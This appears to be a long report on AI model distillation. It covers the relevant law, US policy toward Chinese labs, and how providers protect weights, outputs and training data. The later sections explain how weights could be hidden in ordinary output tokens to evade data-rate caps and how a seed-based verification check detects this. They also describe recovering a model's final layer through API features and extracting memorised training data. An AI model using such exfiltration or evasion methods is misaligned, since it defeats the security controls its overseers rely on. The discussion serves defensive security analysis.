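To win a contract claim, a provider must show that the distiller agreed to enforceable terms, broke them and caused a loss. Courts generally hold people to terms they accepted by clicking a button, even if they gave a false name. In 2022, a federal judge in California found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and having contractors use fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

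The provider also has to sue the right party. If a Chinese lab buys access through a reseller, the reseller may be the one that accepted the terms. A company that buys saved conversations from a vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to the provider's terms. The provider could accuse the buyer of inducing the vendor to break its contract, but would have to show that the buyer knew about the terms.

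Loss is also hard to prove. If a distiller paid for every answer, the provider has lost only the business that went to the student model, and outsiders can't tell how much of that model's quality came from copying.

Even if a company proves a breach of contract, its claim might fail, because US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2024, a federal judge relied on this rule in dismissing X's claims against Bright Data, which scraped public posts from the social network. Other courts have let similar contract claims proceed, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that users regularly violate AI companies' terms, and they doubt that the terms are enforceable. They consider bans on building competing models even weaker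 than bans on harmful uses.

A lawsuit between two legal-research companies raises a similar issue without the false identities. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase alleges that Alexi used a licensed database of court decisions to train and run a competing AI product. Fastcase knows who signed its licence, which gives it a large advantage over a provider trying to work out who controls 24,000 accounts.

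### Who owns machine-written text?

US copyright protects original works by human authors. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose only listed author was an AI system. The Copyright Office says that writing a prompt doesn't normally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. Claude's answer to a maths question therefore probably has no copyright owner. If an answer repeats a customer's own code, the customer owns that part.

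OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in an output. If OpenAI sued a distiller for copying answers, the distiller might be the only party with any claim to own them.

Copyright can stop a company from training a competing product on text that people wrote. In 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal-research tool on rival Thomson Reuters' summaries of court rulings. Ross appealed. Human editors had written those summaries, so the ruling is of little use to a company trying to protect text its model wrote.

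Encrypting hidden reasoning traces probably doesn't fill this gap. US law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the traces may not be copyrighted.

### Can something sold to the public be secret?

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. In the US, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily work it out, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The defendant must also have obtained, disclosed or used it improperly. Reverse engineering isn't improper, but misrepresentation is, which helps the owner against a distiller who used a false identity.

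Answers that users can see are poor candidates for trade secret protection. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat them as secret when thousands of users can get them. It adds that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract forbids it.

The provider's best argument for misappropriation may be the scale of the copying. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that a company could have misappropriated a database of insurance quotes by copying them in bulk with a bot, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. Distillation differs because that database already existed, while a model generates most of its answers only when the distiller submits questions it has chosen.

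Hidden reasoning fits the test much better. Providers withhold it, encrypt it and train models not to reveal it, and competitors would find it valuable. A defendant would still argue that the protection wasn't reasonable. By May 2026, Anthropic had told Matthew Green that it saw no security implications in the flaw he found in its encrypted blocks. DeepSeek allegedly exploited that flaw in July. The law requires only reasonable precautions, but Anthropic's reply would still be awkward to defend in court.

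A trade-secret claim would be much weaker against someone who reconstructs plausible reasoning from visible answers and summaries, because that person never obtained the secret trace. Like encryption, the claim would therefore protect the exact trace better than the ability it demonstrates.

The closest case may be a 2025 lawsuit by the medical AI company OpenEvidence. The company accused a co-founder of its rival Pathway Medical of posing as a medical professional to get access to OpenEvidence's chatbot, then prompting it to reveal its system prompt.

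Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are bringing trade secret claims partly because other intellectual-property law gives them little protection. These claims can be hard to prove. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had benefited from secrets taken by departing xAI staff. The judge found that xAI hadn't made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was getting or using the secrets. A provider suing a company that bought leaked traces would probably need similar evidence of what the buyer knew.

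### When does using an account become a break-in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under it, usually only if it has lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion.

In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. An ordinary customer who secretly trains a model on Claude's answers is in much the same position.

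A company is in a worse legal position once the provider has shut it out. In 2016, an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had continued to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network address. The court ruled this way even though the Facebook users involved had given Power Ventures permission. A lab that opens new accounts under false names after Anthropic has banned its old ones seems to be in a similar position, and a lab that uses stolen API keys seems to be in a worse one. Just Security suggests that the law applied in the Power Ventures case may suit the distillation campaigns better than trade-secret charges do.

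How the law applies is less clear when someone uses prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning through an ordinary account. The provider's server accepted the request, but the provider clearly meant to keep that text hidden.

All these claims are also harder to enforce abroad. Just Security concedes that US prosecutors would have trouble enforcing an indictment against people in China, and a provider with a civil judgment would have similar trouble collecting damages. A lawsuit would be a much greater threat to a California startup that broke the same terms than it is to Moonshot.

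### What can users claim?

Users often have a stronger claim than the provider because privacy law doesn't depend on owning the text. Their main difficulty is finding out that someone took it.

The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic messages in transit, but usually allows it if one party consents. A browser add-on that copies prompts as the user sends them could easily violate this law. Its publisher would argue that users consented during setup. Urban VPN could make that argument only about users who saw the updated setup screen.

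Trackers are harder to challenge under federal law because the chatbot company is a party to the conversation and may have consented by installing them. California generally requires everyone in the conversation to consent, and lets people claim $5,000 per violation. The proposed class action over trackers on Perplexity's home page is one attempt to hold chatbot and tracking companies responsible. If such a case succeeds, the companies could owe a very large total to thousands of users, even if each user lost little.

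Interception law also applies poorly to a router, since the customer deliberately sends it the text. If the operator later sells the conversations, the customer may have to rely on the contract, data-protection law or rules against deceptive business practices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the last approach in 2024, when it required the antivirus company Avast to pay $16.5 million for selling browsing data collected through software it advertised as protecting privacy. Avast's conduct resembles Urban VPN's, although the case didn't concern AI chats.

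The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers people who are mentioned in a conversation but never took part in it. A company needs a legal basis to collect personal data and must meet stricter conditions for health information. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules still apply when a company gathers published agent logs that anyone can download. If a log contains medical details about a user's colleague, the colleague has rights over them even if someone else published the log.

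Data-protection law could also help the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude. Chinese law generally requires a company to tell people which other parties will receive their personal information, and to get separate consent when consent is its legal basis for sending that information abroad. A Kimi user whose files Moonshot secretly sent to Anthropic might therefore have a better claim against Moonshot than Anthropic does.

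### What has Washington done?

The US government has accused Chinese companies much more readily than it has punished them. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSTM-4 memorandum | Share information, improve defences and consider penalties | Issued April 23, 2026 |
| H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | List foreign distillers publicly and authorise sanctions | Approved by a House committee on April 22, but not law |
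| Bill for federal guidance on distillation | Have the government's standards institute help companies defend themselves | Proposed in October |
| Trade blacklisting of DeepSeek | Restrict its access to American technology | Approved by officials in 2025, but held back |
| Financial sanctions over distillation | Block companies' property and transactions | Threatened in July, with none reported since |
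| Rule on overseas computing | Limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips abroad | In force since November 19 |

NSTM-4 is a memorandum from the White House science office to the heads of federal departments. It names no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises in the memorandum to tell AI companies about the campaigns and who is behind them, help the companies coordinate, and develop best practices with industry. On penalties, the administration says only that it will "explore a range of measures". The day after the memorandum's release, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about the campaigns and sent a formal message to Beijing.

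Competition law may slow the coordination promised in the memo, because AI companies are rivals and their lawyers worry about what the companies may tell each other. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the FTC issue a statement like their 2014 one on sharing cybersecurity information, and that Congress then pass an exemption from competition law. Most narrow exchanges, such as details of fraudulent account networks, are probably lawful already, according to Just Security. An agreement among providers to deny a particular startup access would be much harder to defend.

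H.R. 8283 goes further and would give the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the networks that supply their accounts, and to document any help from foreign governments. The government would also publish a list of attackers and update its findings for three years. These findings could provide some of the evidence that the September advisory lacked, if the published version explains how the government reached them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it covers attacks on American closed-source models.

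The bill would allow sanctions but not require them. Officials would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The president could also block a company's property. Just Security describes this discretion as useful leverage, since the government could offer not to impose sanctions if a company stopped distilling.

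The bill was introduced on April 15, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee approved an amended version a week later. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Congress could also attach it to the annual defence bill, which the House passed by 219 votes to 206 in July, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill's negotiated text on December 8, but both chambers and the president still had to approve it.

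The more recent, narrower bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Penalties and their limits

Under existing law, the US government can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved DeepSeek's listing but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) traces the story to Reuters, which cited two people familiar with the matter. The panel acted in 2025, so its decision can't have been based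 on the 2026 distillation claims.

SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the threat of financial penalties in July. By mid-October, the government still hadn't blacklisted any company over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November, the government added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, but the official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), was a risk that they would divert advanced chips.

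Blacklisting might not stop distillation. Z.ai has been blacklisted since January 2025 for its alleged role in China's military modernisation, yet Anthropic says the company ran a distillation campaign against Claude in June and July 2026. The listing restricts what Z.ai can legally receive from American suppliers, but Z.ai allegedly reached Claude through accounts that hid its identity.

Restrictions on computing power may do more, because a distiller still needs chips to train the student model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It also says that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, which one unnamed person blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence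 that the providers' defences work, but the delay may have other causes.

China has promised to retaliate if the US goes further. On July 27, its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that in September the Foreign Ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation. According to Just Security, China's most effective response would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, which American industry would struggle to replace.

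The ministry's comparison is weak wherever a Chinese model's licence allows distillation, as R1's does.

### Are AI companies objecting to what they did themselves?

American companies face a more serious charge of hypocrisy over the books and websites they used to train their models. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic, which has complained about distillation, paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books downloaded from pirate libraries. In a May complaint, the publisher Cognella (2026) alleges that Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of physical books without permission, and that Claude's weights contain near-verbatim copies of some works. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". By November, Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* was reporting similar allegations against the companies behind Musk's model, Grok.

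Just Security responds to the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that the accused Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts to get around deliberate restrictions, that their models may end up in military systems, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. The last point is a real difference, since authors who sued Anthropic won a large settlement and Anthropic has little prospect of getting one from Moonshot. The military argument may justify government action, but it doesn't refute the charge of hypocrisy, and it wouldn't apply to a French startup that distilled Claude.

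Pirate libraries also bypass restrictions on access, which weakens the argument about fraudulent accounts. In June 2025, before the settlement, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic can consistently say that learning from other people's work is acceptable but obtaining it dishonestly is wrong. On that view, Anthropic was also wrong to obtain pirated books, and a distiller who got the answers honestly would have done nothing wrong except break a contract.

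Authors have a better copyright claim than Anthropic because they wrote their books and hold copyright in them, while Claude's answers probably have no author in law. But Anthropic has the clearer complaint about a direct competitor using its work, since a model distilled from Claude can compete for the same customers, whereas a chatbot trained on a novel doesn't usually replace that novel.

### Terms that bar competitors

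Contract terms that ban customers from building "competing" products also protect providers from ordinary competition. A company that sells a general-purpose model competes with a very wide range of software, so the ban can cover much of what a startup might want to make. If every leading provider has similar terms, the startup can't avoid the ban by switching to another closed model.

US antitrust law doesn't forbid such terms outright. A challenger would normally have to show that the provider has market power and that the terms harm competition, and a court would then weigh that harm against any benefits. The provider would argue that nobody will spend billions of dollars on a model that rivals can copy cheaply. That is a reasonable argument for some protection, but a provider's terms have no expiry date and cover text that the provider may not own, whereas copyright and patents give creators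 a limited right in return for a creative work or disclosure.

Open models are the main alternative to closed ones, and many of the best come from China. China's Commerce Ministry cited an appeal by nearly 200 American startups that asked Washington not to cut off their access to these models. Just Security warns that financial sanctions on Chinese developers would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on their models. Those companies could still use American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. But such sanctions, combined with strict terms on closed models, would leave small American companies with fewer models they could legally distill.

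## How does protecting outputs compare with protecting training data and weights?

The law gives a provider little control over answers that it sells to anyone who pays. The weights and training data of a closed model are easier to control because customers never need a copy of either, so the provider can try to keep them on its own computers. It has to send outputs to customers, so it can only influence who gets them and what they contain.

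### Three assets side by side

The sizes in the table assume one byte per weight and four bytes per token, about the size of an English token in plain text.

| | Training data | Weights | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to hold a copy | Developer, and often its data suppliers | Developer, and any company that hosts the model | Provider, customer and any intermediary |
| Size | Tens of terabytes, but the most valuable parts may be a few gigabytes | 1 terabyte for a trillion weights | 8 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer |
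| Signs of theft | Unusual access or transfers | Unusual access or a very large transfer | Patterns across many accounts, or none for a single stolen chat |
| What the owner can still stop | Further copying | Further copying, but not use of the stolen model | Further answers |
| What a thief gains | Private text and the ingredients for a model | The complete model, without the provider's filters | Private text, or material for a partial copy |

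Developers collect much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they seldom have exclusive control of it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report by the research organisation RAND that introduced the security levels AI companies now refer to, gives this as one reason for concentrating on weights. Weights are also easier to protect because most work with a model doesn't require reading them in full. Researchers can usually work through software that runs the model but doesn't let them copy the weights.

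Some training data is harder to steal because there is so much of it. The 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3 would fill about 59 terabytes. But the 800,000 selected examples it later used for R1 probably came to 3 or 4 billion tokens, or 12 to 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

If a company monitors a server that normally sends short answers, it should notice a terabyte of model weights leaving it. But RAND warns that companies often monitor backups and researchers' temporary copies less carefully than the main copy. When a browser add-on steals a chat, the provider may see nothing unusual because the theft happens on the user's computer.

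Stolen outputs, training data and weights can't be recovered once copied, but a provider can stop an attacker from collecting more outputs by cutting off access to the model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used an improperly obtained API key to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors kept the answers they had already received. If they had taken the weights, they could still be using the model. RAND cites reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and considers at least one of these leaks the permanent loss of a leading model.

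Someone who steals a model's weights can run them without the provider's safety software. They need only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its parts), which the weights may reveal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the company's report, notes that Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with more filters that block dangerous requests, so a thief who took its weights would have Mythos 5.

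### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels according to which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

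| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
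| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

Distillation is one of the 38 methods because it can give an attacker a working substitute for the weights. RAND's levels therefore include some limits on queries, but they are mainly meant to keep the weights, a single very large file, from being stolen or leaked.

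The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal business, and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". One expert told RAND that even on classified government networks, which are meant to be isolated, automated tests found about 300 unintended communications a year with the outside.

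### What laboratories say they meet

Anthropic adopted ASL-3, the third level on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can exploit several unknown software flaws in sequence. Anthropic says no developer of frontier models can stop such attackers yet.

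The ten listed controls include a limit on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly logins for staff with special cloud privileges. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are broadly at RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind has claimed only SL2. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, which is higher than the level the company says it has achieved.

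The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), would put the most important models on networks with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic said in its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

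*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached weights, source code or conversations. That account is consistent with Anthropic's practice of separating its networks, but the incident provides little evidence of how well the weights would withstand a direct attack.

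The other incident was the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials said the alleged aim was to record conversations about the company's technology. Such a recording could reveal a training method, though it couldn't capture a terabyte of model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can share such know-how in a brief conversation, and proposes a separate set of security levels for it.

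### Why a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop distillation

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. For comparison, Anthropic attributed a little over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the total would be

16,000,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 128 gigabytes

Those 128 gigabytes are about an eighth of the size of the weights. The difference in size helps the defender a little, but it matters far more that the provider intended to send that data.

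Suppose the provider sends its customers 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. It can't cap total output below that without turning customers away. A distiller that collects 128 gigabytes over 100 days receives 1.28 gigabytes a day, or 0.13% of the traffic. Divided among 24,000 accounts, the total is about 5 megabytes per account. Halving the cap would slow the distiller down, but it would also refuse half of everyone else's requests.

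Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack makes size look even less useful as a defence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines one as involving about 10,000 transcripts or more, along with a real improvement in the student model's coding, hacking or biology skills. Ten thousand transcripts would take up 80 megabytes at 2,000 tokens each, or 4 gigabytes if they were long agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each.

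Unlike outputs, weights are not supposed to reach customers at all. A thief has to find a route for copying them out, and a company can slow every route by capping the rate at which data leaves. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the aim as a rate that allows backups but makes unauthorised copying slow enough for the company to notice and stop it. At 5 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 200 days.

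But an attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in the customers' 1,000 gigabytes of answers, using the model's random choices of tokens to encode them. The attacker could then pose as a customer to collect the replies and decode them. Anyone else reading the replies would see ordinary text.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for stolen weights hidden in a model's outputs. The provider records the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then runs the model with the same seed and tests whether it would have picked the same tokens. Rounding can make two runs differ slightly even without tampering, which leaves an attacker some room to hide data. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of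 the traffic's capacity for hidden data. For a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, that would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200, by which time the stolen model might be out of date.

A distiller would pass this check every time, because it wants exactly the tokens that the model would normally choose.

The check has limits even for weights. It guards against a hijacked server, but not against a model that gives away its weights as intended behaviour, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small open models. A provider also has to limit the total data leaving all its servers, because an attacker who controlled 10,000 of them would need only 100 megabytes from each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) adds that a thief can compress weights before sending them. Compressing them to a tenth of their size would cut the 200 days to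 20.

Hiding a model's reasoning can help protect its weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing reasoning tokens before an answer leaves the isolated area, since sending out less text allows a lower cap on outgoing data. If OpenAI's sample response were typical, the cap could be about one-seventh as high without the reasoning. A provider that sends the reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks loses this advantage.

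### Recovering weights from answers

A customer can sometimes work out part of a model's weights without getting into its servers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how this can happen in the last step of the calculation, where the model turns its internal state into a score for each possible token:

scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the internal state (a list of h numbers), and W is the final layer of weights. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns.

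Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary freely. Suppose a model has only three tokens and h is 2. Each answer's three scores are a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Anyone who collects enough of them can find the plane. In a real model, the same calculation reveals h and recovers W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

APIs didn't return complete lists of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Using these features together revealed the remaining scores. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

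OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. A provider can block this route by withholding token probabilities or by not letting customers combine the two features. It loses little by doing so, because most customers want only the text.

The final layer is also a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an h of 16,000, it would contain 3.2 billion weights, or 0.3% of a model with a trillion weights. A competitor who extracted this layer would learn something about the model's design but couldn't run the model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could extract much more this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Nobody has publicly recovered a complete frontier model from its answers.

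### Recovering training data from answers

Models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it to users. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a way to make ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce memorised text. For about $200 in queries, they collected more than 10,000 passages that matched text from the web word for word, some of which contained real people's contact details.

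OpenAI later blocked that type of request. The block stops one way of extracting memorised training text, but the text remains in the weights, so a different request might still work. Developers can reduce the problem by removing private details and duplicate passages from the data before training, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. They can't easily do this for a model they have already trained.

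Data from the later stages of training is more commercially sensitive, because companies write or buy carefully chosen examples for those stages. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got models to reproduce significant amounts of this data. They compared outputs with the original examples by meaning, because word-for-word matching would have missed most of the reproduced material. When they trained a base model on the recovered examples, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

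Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, so it is unclear how much of this material a customer could get from Claude or GPT. They also point out that if a teacher's answers contain pieces of its training examples, a student that learns from those answers is indirectly training on the teacher's data. A distiller may therefore get some of those few valuable gigabytes without breaking into the computers that store them.

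Stolen weights would make all of this easier. A thief could run the model as often as they liked, without filters or monitoring by the provider, and search for memorised text. They would also see the full reasoning and every token's probability, so anyone who steals the weights gets the outputs too.

### Which loss is worse?

For a provider, losing the weights is worse than any single distillation campaign. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief would get the result of such spending at once. A distiller gets an incomplete copy and has to pay for its own training. But providers say distillation is happening constantly, while none of the 2026 incidents described here reached any weights. Over a year, a provider could plausibly lose more to distillation than to weight theft.

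Users have the most to fear from leaked or stolen outputs. If a data broker obtains someone's chat about an illness, keeping the model's weights safe does nothing for that person's privacy. Stolen weights would hardly affect users unless the developer had trained on their conversations and the model had memorised something private. Stolen training data could harm them more directly if it contained those conversations in readable form.

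The public's interest depends on what the model can do. If it can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, stolen weights are the most dangerous loss, because the thief can remove any remaining safeguards and the provider can't switch the model off. Anthropic (2026) proposes that US law treat the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A distilled copy may also lack safeguards, but it will probably be weaker. Open models reduce this difference. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* judges GLM 5.3, which anyone can get, to be as capable as Mythos 5. If so, stealing Mythos 5 would add less danger than its restricted release suggests.

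### Is weight security wasted if rivals can copy outputs?

Weight security is worthwhile even when a rival can distill a model from its outputs, because distillation gives the rival less than theft would. Much of the protection for outputs also depends on weight security, since encrypting a model's reasoning achieves little if someone can steal the model and generate as much reasoning as they want.

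Better defences against distillation can make theft of the weights more likely. Suppose a rival values the stolen weights at $100 million and a distilled copy at $60 million. Stealing would cost it $50 million, including the risk of getting caught, and distilling would cost $5 million. It would gain $50 million from theft and $55 million from distillation, so it would distil. If stricter account checks and altered answers raised the cost of distilling to $20 million, the gain from distillation would fall to $40 million and theft would become the better choice. Anthropic makes the same argument without numbers in its August report, saying it expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the other routes.

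A company should therefore strengthen both kinds of protection together, but not equally for every model. Moving from SL3 to SL5 would be very expensive. If a model is already on sale and will be outdated in six months, much of that money would protect an advantage that rivals are eroding anyway. The case for SL5 is much stronger for a model that a company keeps for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable future models to earn more by speeding up research inside the company than by answering customers. Such a model's outputs could stay on the isolated network with its weights, so a distiller would have to break in to get either.
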